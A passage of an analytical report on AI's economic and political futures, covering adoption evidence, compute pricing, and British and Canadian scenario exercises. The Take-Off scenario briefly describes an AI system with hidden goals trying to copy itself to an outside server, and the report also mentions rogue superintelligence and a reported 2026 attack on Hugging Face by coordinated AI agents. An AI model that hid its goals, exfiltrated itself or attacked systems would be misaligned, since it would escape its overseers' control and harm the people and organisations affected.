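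Two readings eight months apart cannot show which path is more likely. Rounding alone means the true rise could be from three to five points, which would put the straight-line result between 42% and 55%.

The definitions matter more than the arithmetic, because the Census figure counts firms that use AI, while the British descriptions of Slow Burn and Open Frontier refer to firms that have integrated it. Half of American firms could use AI in 2030 and the scenario could still be Slow Burn, if most of them used it only to edit emails. To tell the scenarios apart, a survey would have to measure how many of a firm's procedures depend on AI and how often a person has to approve the AI's work.

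### From capability to job losses

Forecasts of mass displacement often start from what AI can do and move straight to lost jobs. The argument needs several premises in between:

1. AI can do most of the tasks in a job.
2. Employers put it into routine use for those tasks.
3. It costs less than the employee, including the cost of checking its work.
4. Employers let it do enough without approval to need fewer people.
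5. The time it saves turns into finished work.
6. Employers cut staff instead of producing more.

The evidence on AI's capability is strong for some tasks but weaker for whole jobs. According to figures cited by the Government Office for Science, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and about 70% in Britain, are exposed to AI. A job is exposed if AI could perform, assist with or speed up its tasks. These figures include both managers who use AI to prepare for meetings and clerks whom AI could replace, so they are not estimates of jobs at risk.

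Routine use is growing, as the Census figures show, but the office cites research by the AI company Anthropic which found that actual use was a fraction of what was feasible. A sceptic can take this gap as proof that organisations resist change, while someone who expects rapid displacement can take it as a sign that many changes are still to come. A single measurement fits both readings, so telling which is right will require measurements over time.

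High costs could keep AI from replacing workers even where it works well, though the British scenarios with the most displacement assume that an AI system is much cheaper than a worker.

An AI's autonomy has a large effect on how many people an employer needs. Suppose ten caseworkers spend half their time writing letters. AI drafts every letter almost instantly, but checking one takes 40% as long as writing it did. The work would then need seven people. If they checked only one letter in ten, it would need just over five, even though the AI is no more capable.

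Some employers and users are giving AI systems more autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public connectors, software that lets AI systems use outside tools, and sorted them by how much they allowed a system to do. New finance connectors that appeared between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let AI trade and transfer assets as well as read data, though this does not show that banks use them.

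Software provides more direct evidence of delegation. In one analysis by Anthropic, AI did the task itself in 79% of conversations with the company's coding tool, which the analysis counted as automation, and worked alongside a person in 21%. But programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes delegation safer than in a family court.

People also resist delegating work to AI for reasons other than quality. In one study the office cites, 90% of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. This preference protects jobs in which customers meet the worker, such as counselling, much more than jobs such as reconciling a supermarket's invoices, where shoppers never find out who did the work.

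Even widespread, trusted use may produce less finished work than the time savings suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and those steps can delay releases. The amount of code that AI writes may therefore be a poor guide to job losses, though the gap between coding and releases may narrow if AI takes over reviewing and testing too.

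The last premise concerns demand. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30%, a firm has to sell about 43% more to keep all its staff (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Lower prices may bring in enough customers, as they sometimes have when machines made a product cheaper. But if many firms cut jobs at once, people have less to spend and demand falls. The Government Office for Science describes both effects and leaves open which will be stronger. It assumes the favourable result in Augmented Growth and the unfavourable one in Transformation Economy.

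An argument with many premises is easy to doubt. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six held would be about 26% (0.8⁶). This figure would understate the probability that an employee loses her job to AI, because that could happen in other ways.

An employer might stop hiring because she expects AI to do the work later, even if she does not yet use it routinely. British evidence is consistent with this, since hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for those more exposed to AI, but the office finds little robust evidence that AI is the cause. A broker could also lose her job at a firm that has never used AI. In Transformation Economy, many businesses that act as intermediaries collapse because their customers can use AI instead.

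## Compute prices

The evidence on what AI costs an employer concerns two different prices, which can move in opposite directions. The rent for AI chips rose sharply during 2026, while several studies found that a given quality of AI output had been getting much cheaper.

### Four prices

A hospital that wants AI to draft its discharge letters could run a model itself on rented machines. It would then pay by the chip-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI processor. A common processor is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

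Most customers pay an AI company per token rather than renting chips. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the cost of running AI agents on coding tasks. At low effort, the model wrote only 3.6% of the tokens, but these accounted for 54% of the cost.

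The price of a fixed level of performance is what a customer pays for a model to reach that level, such as answering 80% of a set of science questions correctly. It can fall even if no company cuts the price of an existing model, because a new, cheaper model may do as well as last year's best.

The price of a completed task covers everything the hospital spends to get a letter it can send, including failed drafts and the time of the doctor who reads them.

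These prices can move in opposite directions. If the hospital switches to a model that costs half as much per token but writes five times as many tokens while it reasons, the AI cost of each letter is two and a half times as high.

### Price and scarcity in the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science describes prices and shortages in words, without figures.

| Scenario | What AI costs | How scarce compute is | What firms do |
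|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Competition on price makes it widely affordable | Shortages slow progress after 2028 but do not hold back adoption | Mostly rent from cloud companies; a few run their own models |
| Open Frontier | Intense competition keeps it affordable | Disrupted supply chains limit use of the best closed systems | Switch to open-weight models that need less compute |
| Augmented Growth | Not stated | Demand has outgrown power grids and data centres | Ration AI, and keep people involved in most tasks |
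| Transformation Economy | Far less than an employee for most work, but a great deal for research that needs much compute | Supply has grown, though not fast enough in Britain | Automate many remote jobs and buy computing from the rest of Europe |
| Take-Off | Far less than an employee, even though the public gets systems about six months behind the best | Some limits remain | Automate widely |

In Slow Burn, compute is too scarce for AI to keep improving quickly but plentiful enough for everyone who wants to use it. Both can be true if developers need enormous numbers of chips for each new model while cautious customers need few. The 2028 crash in AI shares also cuts investment, and developers then turn from building stronger models to selling the ones they have.

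In Augmented Growth, the shortage of computing power protects jobs. A law firm that can get only half the computing it wants has to choose between automating contract review and automating legal research, and its staff keep doing the other. The office lists compute limits, law and social expectations among the reasons people stay involved in most work. If data centres caught up with demand, compute limits would no longer protect jobs.

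### How prices fall while compute stays scarce

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $2. A year later the rent is $3, but better software lets the chip produce six million tokens an hour. A million tokens now cost 50 cents, a quarter of the old price, even though the chip costs more to rent.

Customers use more tokens at the lower price. If they want 20 times as many, they need 3.3 times as many chip-hours as before (20 ÷ 6). Unless suppliers have expanded their capacity to match, some of this demand will go unmet.

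Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's publications, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure is higher because it also counts chips' memory and how fast they exchange data, which matter a great deal when a model is answering requests. Even so, in November 2026 Epoch AI described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Part of any such increase may come from higher rents for computing, so growth in spending can overstate how much more computing a company gets.

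Sellers sometimes respond to a shortage by limiting access instead of raising prices. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*, a leading AI app in China made free users who hit their limit wait a week, and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. An index of subscription prices would not show this shortage, because existing subscribers paid the same as before.

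### Chips, memory and electricity in 2026

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026, according to the trading platform Ornn, although four-year-old computer hardware usually gets cheaper. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that companies had turned to the H100 because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

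| Nvidia chip | Ornn rent per hour, 7 September | Rise since January, in two reports | List price at the cloud company Nebius from 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 35% or 54% | $4.50 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 160% or 143% | $5.40 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 120% or 111% | $8.50 |

The rises since January come from Ornn's data, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published. The first figure for each chip is from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and the second is from a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The two reports may have used data from different days. They also label the figures 9% and 143% differently, so one of them is probably wrong. The Russian report gives them as the smallest and largest rises since January, while Asianet Newsable gives them as the gap between actual rents and what steady depreciation would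 have produced.

The measured change in rent also depends on the starting date. Rents for most of these chips fell in the first quarter, and those for the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering. By the Russian report's figures, the H100's rent doubled from that low point.

Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertisements was $3.53. Nebius was asking $4.50 that month. The direction of change over the year is clear, but a planner who uses the wrong source could misjudge the price of an H100-hour by more than half.

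There is less evidence on memory prices. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised the rental price of memory in its ordinary servers by about 41%, from $0.0032 to $0.0045 per gibibyte-hour. At the new rate, 100 gibibytes cost about $324 for a 30-day month, up from $230. AI agents often use such servers to open files and run programs, so the increase makes agents more expensive to run. But these prices come from one company, and they do not show what chip makers pay for the much faster memory inside AI processors.

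Electricity restricts AI mainly by limiting how many chips can run. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and power costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 28 cents an hour. That is about a tenth of the $2.74 rent, so doubling the power price would raise the cost of a chip-hour by only about 10%. By contrast, a data centre that cannot get a grid connection cannot run its chips at any price. *All articles*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, describes a test that ranks hardware by how many agents it can support per megawatt, because available power increasingly limits AI capacity.

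The power needs of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every year in the data Epoch AI collected up to 2025. If that continued, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. The trend may break before then, for example because of a power shortage.

### The price of fixed performance

All the main estimates show the price of a fixed level of performance falling, but at very different rates. In the table, a tenfold annual fall means a customer pays a tenth as much after a year.

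| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, simple index | The same model, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40%, or 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a test, including the number of tokens used | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI | Level of performance, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
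| Earlier Epoch AI study | Score on a test, per token | About three years to 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Among the best-value models, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on a set of hard science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. For software engineering, the central estimate was also about 5-fold, but the 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half because there were only 13 data points. The software estimate is the least certain of the three, though it would interest employers most because software engineering is the closest to paid work.

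*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines prices across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from test scores, estimated how price varied with capability, and tracked the price of the same capability from month to month. That price fell by an estimated 40% (95% interval: 10% to 59%). When Zhu dropped six tests whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the estimated fall shrank to 29%, and the interval included zero.

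Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Customers looking for a bargain ignore overpriced models, but when Gundlach and colleagues included every model, they found slower price falls, about 4-fold for science and 7-fold for mathematics. The choice of models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because even the cheapest models in the top quarter of Zhu's capability scale fell in price by only 57% a year, or 2.3-fold.

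Some of the remaining difference arises because the estimates cover different periods. Zhu's data include early 2026, and the quality-adjusted index did not fall between January and July of that year. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the comparison. Prices fell so irregularly that the average rate in one period is a poor predictor of the rate in the next. The 900-fold figure is the least useful for planning. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last, and a price per token does not account for the extra tokens that newer models use.

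Old capabilities became cheaper to buy, but the best available performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score from its o3 model on one set of puzzles.

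### What an accepted result costs

A test question has a known answer, so checking it costs almost nothing. Most office work has no answer key. Suppose an insurer uses AI to summarise claims. Each attempt costs $4 in compute and $10 for an employee to check, and half of the attempts are good enough. If each attempt has the same chance whatever happened before, the insurer needs two attempts on average for each summary it accepts:

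cost per accepted result = (compute + checking) ÷ success rate = ($4 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $28

If the price of compute falls by 90%, the cost falls to ($0.40 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $20.80, which saves the insurer only 26%. Even if compute were free, the cost would be $20.

| Change | Compute | Checking | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $10 | 50% | $28.00 |
| Compute ten times cheaper | $0.40 | $10 | 50% | $20.80 |
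| Checking takes half as long | $4 | $5 | 50% | $18.00 |
| AI succeeds more often | $4 | $10 | 90% | $15.56 |

Suppose an employee could write the summary herself for $25. AI breaks even when an attempt costs $2.50 in compute, since ($2.50 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $25. If she could do it for $18, AI would cost more even if compute were free, because checking alone costs $20 per accepted summary. The insurer would need a more reliable system or a quicker way to check.

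Cheap compute matters far more where a machine can check the work. If software tests can check a piece of code for 10 cents, a tenfold fall in the compute price cuts the cost of an accepted result from $8.20 to $1. Falling prices should therefore affect programmers sooner than claims handlers.

Spending more on compute can also save money. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given the original description of one software fault fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. If each low-effort attempt cost $4 to run and $10 to check, an accepted fix would cost $29.79. If high effort tripled the compute bill to $12, that would drop to $22.22. More structured descriptions of the same fault had a combined success rate of 99.6%, so clearer instructions might have achieved as much as higher effort. Effort made less difference on the study's other four tasks, mostly because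 the agents nearly always solved them.

The weakest assumption in the insurer's case is that the attempts are independent. An AI system might always handle simple claims and always fail on complicated ones, so a second attempt at a complicated claim would be wasted. The insurer would then do better to try once and pass failures to the employee. If each summary she writes costs $25, the average cost would be $14 + (0.5 × $25) = $26.50, slightly more than having her write them all. If compute cost a tenth as much, the average would be $22.90.

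Nobody has convincingly shown how fast the price of completed tasks is changing across the market. Zhu reported a result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in November 2026. The study had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The revised estimates range from large price falls to large rises. They cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure, so they cannot confirm or refute it.

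Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers more encouraging evidence on long tasks. Among the tasks that AI completed, its cost relative to a person's did not rise with task length. But AI fails at many more of the long tasks, and those it completes may be unusually cheap. An employer would also have to pay for the failures.

### The scenarios against the evidence

Conditions in late 2026 most resemble the shortage in Augmented Growth. Chip rents were rising, power was a constraint, and customers were being turned away from at least one popular app. Whether the shortage will last until 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If that is right, the physical limit on automation would loosen considerably, though rents could stay high if firms found uses for all those agents.

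Slow Burn requires enough spare computing that supply does not hold back adoption, the opposite of the chip market in 2026. Rents fell early that year, which shows that the market can turn within months, and the crash that the office imagines for 2028 would probably free many chips. The scenario's claim that competition lowers prices has better evidence. Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, which face more competition because any cloud company can offer them. In mathematics, the cost of a given score fell 12-fold a year when they included closed models but 5-fold for open-weight models alone, and they attribute such gaps to shrinking profit margins. In science the gap was small, so competition's contribution is uncertain.

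Open Frontier assumes that firms short of compute will settle for cheaper open-weight models. That is plausible, because in November 2025 open-weight models already offered much of the best value at low and middle cost, though closed models scored highest. The move from new Nvidia chips to older ones in 2026 was a similar substitution, but it also shows a weakness in the scenario, because the older chips became more expensive too. Open-weight models run on the same scarce chips as closed ones, so switching to them helps in a shortage only to the extent that they need fewer chip-hours per job.

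The evidence leaves the most doubt about the Transformation Economy scenario, in which an AI worker costs far less than a person. Two companies dominate the market in that scenario, so competition might do little to hold prices down, though better algorithms still could. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold each year, after removing the effects of competition and better hardware.

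Timing is the larger difficulty, because employers in 2030 would be buying a capability that appeared only in 2029, and new capabilities tend to be expensive. Suppose such a system costs £200,000 a year to run in January 2029, and the employee it could replace costs £50,000. If the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the system would cost between £20,000 and £40,000 by January 2030, and mass replacement that year would make sense. If it fell by 40% a year, as in Zhu's main estimate, the system would still cost £120,000 then and would not cost less than the employee until the autumn of 2031, even if nobody had to check its work.

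## Political tension

If AI workers became as cheap as Transformation Economy assumes, the people they replaced would have reason to turn against AI, the companies that sell it and the government that allowed it. Scenario writers also describe states competing to have the strongest AI, and governments struggling with AI companies over who may use it. Each conflict needs its own remedies, since retraining might calm voters but would do nothing about an arms race.

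### Jobs, income and public anger

In Transformation Economy, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, AI can do most remote work, and most firms use it to automate jobs instead of expanding. Many of the people they replace end up unemployed or on lower pay, while the gains go mainly to American AI companies and to a minority of professionals and asset owners in Britain. Voters split into winners and losers, large crowds protest, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics. The unrest depends on employers' choices and on who receives the gains, as well as on what AI can do.

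| Scenario | Labour displacement score | Public mood |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI |
| Open Frontier | 3 | Mixed; most people like some uses and fear others |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | Fairly high trust |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Split between winners and the unemployed; large protests |
| Take-Off | 5 | Strong hostility in parts of the population; mass protests |

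Opposition to AI depends on more than job losses. In Slow Burn, the scenario with the fewest job losses, public hostility still keeps some organisations from using AI, particularly in healthcare, education and criminal justice. People there have gained little from AI economically and have seen fake media distort major events. Hostile states have also used AI agents to argue with voters online before elections. The hostility may help explain the low job losses, because it slows adoption.

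Protest has no such effect in Transformation Economy, partly because the scenario excludes new British policy. In reality, large protests would probably push the government to tax AI companies, restrict redundancies or pay displaced workers more. These measures might calm people, or drive investment abroad and cause another dispute, so the scenario cannot show how long the anger would last.

### How 32 people judged the first British set

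The Government Office for Science also consulted members of the public for its first set of scenarios. It worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and Thinks, a research company, which brought together 32 people of varied backgrounds and opinions in three locations. Each person attended one workshop face to face and another online. At the first, they weighed the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints (anything that slows AI down, including regulation) before and after discussing the five scenarios. At the second, they decided which risks and opportunities mattered most and who should act on them.

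| Scenario | Main worry | Main attraction | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Serious accidents, and misuse by criminals or terrorists | Big advances in fields such as medicine | Largely; some thought it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Job losses and inequality | Easier tasks and possible economic growth | Yes; most saw it and the backlash as inevitable |
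| AI "Wild West" | Sophisticated fraud that is hard to police | Help with everything from shopping to detecting heart attacks | Somewhat, if the government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Loss of human autonomy, and cyberattacks | Advanced assistants and safer driverless cars | Opinions differed |
| AI Disappoints | Wasted resources | None of the other scenarios' main dangers | Opinions differed; some remembered earlier hype |

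Participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario. One liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". But none of the scenarios in the set was largely favourable, so nobody could choose a world like Augmented Growth. Participants also said they did not want AI to be too weak to bring real benefits. They agreed most strongly that safety came first and that developers should never sacrifice it for capability.

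They expected job losses, but wanted the government to prevent companies from making staff redundant and to use taxes to help people whose jobs AI did replace.

A sample of 32 people is too small to show how many voters hold a view, and the office acknowledges that it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. Facilitators told participants that the scenarios concentrated on risks, but this warning may not have cancelled the effect of reading five gloomy stories. Relations between countries were not among the four factors, so the workshops did not establish whether people would accept less safety to keep up with a rival state.

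### Rivalry between states

In the British scenarios, better AI creates tension between countries when governments come to believe that being ahead will bring military and economic power. They then restrict rivals' access to chips, put AI into their armed forces and become reluctant to slow AI development for safety. AI also shortens the time for military decisions and makes it harder to tell who launched a cyberattack, so a mistake can start a conflict that neither side wanted.

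Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI but different levels of tension. States launch frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks in both. In Slow Burn, defences are strong enough to prevent serious escalation, but in Open Frontier attackers usually have the advantage and disrupt critical infrastructure.

Conflict can also limit AI capability. In Open Frontier, export controls and fighting in East Asia reduce the supply of chips, and AI progress slows after 2028. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, so a war there could lead to both weaker AI and worse international relations. A planner who expects tension to rise only as AI improves would miss that case.

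### Equal capability, opposite politics

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but they score 5 and 1 for global cooperation.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the leading systems | Several US companies | Two US companies |
| Incidents | Earlier accidents and misuse led governments to cooperate | Serious misuse persists |
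| International rules | Allies share safety standards; compliance elsewhere is partial | None described |
| Military AI | Shared red lines require human involvement in most uses | Many countries rely on foreign technology for defence |
| Britain's position | Well placed to stay near the technological frontier | Dependent on the United States, with little leverage in trade talks |

The most important added assumption is that incidents lead governments to cooperate, but serious incidents happen in both scenarios, so incidents alone cannot explain the difference between them. To cooperate after a cyberattack, governments would have to agree on what went wrong, believe that a common rule would have prevented it, and expect rivals mostly to obey that rule. If they did not agree on the cause, a government might blame the country that made the AI. The office describes the cooperation in Augmented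 Growth but does not explain how governments overcame these obstacles.

Market concentration explains some of the gap. When two companies supply nearly everyone, other countries have little to bargain with, and the United States has less to gain from compromise. But American companies also lead in the Augmented Growth scenario, so their dominance does not rule out cooperation.

The four-point gap also exaggerates the difference in the risk of war. Transformation Economy scores 1, which on the office's scale means rivalry that drives conflict and disrupts supply chains, but its narrative describes economic and military dependence with no arms race. Augmented Growth scores 5 mainly because of agreements among allies. Strategic rivalry continues in that scenario, compliance with the rules is hard to verify, and suspicion of cheating is growing. The written description of its chart puts cooperation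 at only about 4.

### The arms race in Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI systems speed up AI research so much that even a small lead could let one country disable another's defences through cyberwarfare. A government that believes this has a strong reason to race, even if it would prefer to be cautious.

The United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. The American government gets them first. Its Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public has to wait several months more. China's nationalised AI industry is close behind. Major developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to prevent their technology from being stolen.

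The public's six-month lag matters more when progress is fast. If software time horizons kept doubling about every three months, a system six months behind could handle tasks only a quarter as long. Progress in Take-Off is faster still. As a Five Eyes member, Britain would get access before the public but have no control over it, and the office expects such middle powers to lose a great deal of influence.

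The race also weakens safety. A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system, whose real goals are hidden, tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its operators are in a hurry, so they dismiss the warnings and let it run critical systems.

Much of this depends on the assumption that a small lead is decisive. If defences improved as fast as attacks, as they generally do in Slow Burn, a government could tolerate being a few months behind and would have less reason to ignore a warning about its own system.

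### The Canadian security exercise

The Ottawa workshop of 26 March 2025 explored in more detail what a race might lead to. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

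Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three variables. AI progress could follow one of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. The most advanced AI could belong to many developers, a few or one. These possibilities make 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which the organisers chose five.

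| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has the best AI | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, and more reliable | Many companies and countries | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Many companies and countries, unevenly | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
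| Hypercompetition | Controllable superintelligence | Two or more rivals | Catastrophic war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | Controllable superintelligence | One company or state | Global tyranny | Make sure the system serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Nobody controls it | Human extinction | Stop anyone from building it |

The organisers left out AGI as a lasting state because they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They doubted that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

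Participants who discussed rival state-owned superintelligences compared the situation to the Cold War. They feared that one side would misjudge the other's lead and strike first. In the discussion of an American monopoly, several people named nuclear war as the main risk, since an adversary might attack before the gap became too wide. Some thought the mere belief that a country had superintelligence could cause a conflict.

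Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival will gain a decisive lead, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. It could prevent this by sabotaging the rival's data centres, at a loss of 15, including the likely retaliation. Waiting has an expected loss of 20 (0.20 × 100), so the government attacks. If inspections lowered its estimate to 10%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 10 and the government would hold back, even though the rival's AI had not changed. Inspections could also reveal that the rival was further ahead than anyone thought, which would make an attack more likely.

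Participants recommended information sharing and international verification. They also considered export controls necessary, but wanted governments to design them carefully to avoid raising tensions. A country that expects chip restrictions to leave it permanently behind has more reason to act early.

Participants' trust also depended heavily on who owned the technology. Those considering an American monopoly debated whether it could solve major global problems, while those considering a Chinese one identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". A Canadian security official has good reasons to prefer an ally's monopoly, but officials in Beijing presumably have the opposite preference, which makes it harder for either side to stop racing.

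### What the Canadian organisers recommended

The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a good argument for writing a plan, but it does not show which measures are worth taking.

The first proposal is to limit AI that could help attackers build biological or cyber weapons. Governments would encourage the use of reliable AI elsewhere but restrict it in areas such as nuclear launch decisions. Leading powers would negotiate arms control, and companies and states would adopt checks to keep any one faction from taking over the most powerful systems. Nobody would develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable.

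Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which address the dangers of particular scenarios. They suggest pursuing both as soon as possible and call the costs relatively modest. That description of the costs is doubtful for some of the bets. One bet is to remove regulatory barriers to rapid adoption in case AI stalls, and another is to prepare international limits on adoption in case AI takes over too many decisions. A government could work on both, but companies would not know whether to expect fewer rules or more.

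A country that adopts too little AI may fall behind its rivals, and one that adopts too much may lose human control over important decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise that a country may be unable to keep to a sensible middle course unless others do the same. A worldwide halt to superintelligence has a similar difficulty, because countries would most need one when trust between them was lowest. They answer that other governments can prepare agreements for the leading powers to join later. They point out that opinion on what is politically possible shifted suddenly after the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

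### Governments and AI companies

A government can come into conflict with an AI company even when countries are at peace. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces come to depend on the company's system. The government wants a say in who may buy it and what it may do, while the company wants customers and the freedom to develop the next version.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the American government uses policy to influence the country's leading AI companies but does not fully own them. The office suggests that the government could nationalise them by 2040 in Transformation Economy. Differences in American state control therefore do not explain why the two scenarios differ in cooperation.

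In one version of Hypercompetition, five companies (two American, two Chinese and one from another country) each have a superintelligence controlled by a chief executive and a few colleagues. Their governments either chose not to take them over or tried and failed, and the companies can now direct government policy. Some workshop participants expected governments to nationalise the technology once its strategic importance was clear. By then, a company with superintelligence might be able to resist, but acting earlier would mean seizing a private business because of something it had not yet built.

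Nationalisation also creates a new danger, because a leader who already commands the army could use superintelligence to crush any opposition. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest that an international organisation might control the system, with rival military powers as members who could retaliate if one of them tried to seize it. They concede that a small faction could capture this body too. A further problem is that rivals who trusted each other enough to found it would already have settled much of their conflict.

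For a country without a leading AI company, the dispute is mainly about access. In Transformation Economy, a country's access to the best systems can depend on its geopolitical alignment. A British bank could lose its AI supplier because of a quarrel between the British and US governments, and the British government could not nationalise a supplier based in California. The bank could switch to an open-weight model, but in that scenario such models are about 18 months behind the best.

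### Agreements and incidents in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, external auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A few days later, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

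The accord is some evidence that Washington will try to influence AI companies without owning them. Both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume this, so the accord cannot help a planner choose between them. It is also weak evidence about Take-Off, where the government takes control of access because a small lead could decide a war. Companies can easily keep a voluntary promise when it requires no sacrifice. It would be a harder test of the accord if an auditor objected to a profitable product just before its release.

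In Augmented Growth, AI incidents lead to cooperation, and relations between the United States and China provide evidence on that assumption. A serious incident happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Agence France-Presse's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

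The order of events fits the assumption but does not show that the attack led to the dialogue. The two governments were also negotiating over trade and military matters, and might have wanted an agreement on AI anyway. The dialogue also differs from the cooperation in Augmented Growth. It includes China, whereas the scenario's firmest agreements are among American allies. But it involves only talks and an incident channel, which are much less than shared safety standards.

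These events cannot show how either government would behave if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive lead. They also cannot show whether mass unemployment would lead to protest, since job losses on the scale of Transformation Economy had not occurred. The incident channel could provide better evidence sooner, because if an American company lost control of an AI system again, Washington would have to decide, before it knew how bad the damage was, whether to warn Beijing.

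## Plausibility and probability

An official deciding whether to spend money on preventing the arms race in Take-Off will want to know how likely it is, but the Government Office for Science placed estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. Many forecasters would say the report therefore lacks what she needs most.

### The case against numbers

The office defends its choice on the grounds of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of similar houses have burned down, but nobody has a record of economies in which AI does most remote work. The office argues that neither more data nor calculating probabilities can resolve this kind of uncertainty. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, also present the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios as help with decisions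 under deep uncertainty.

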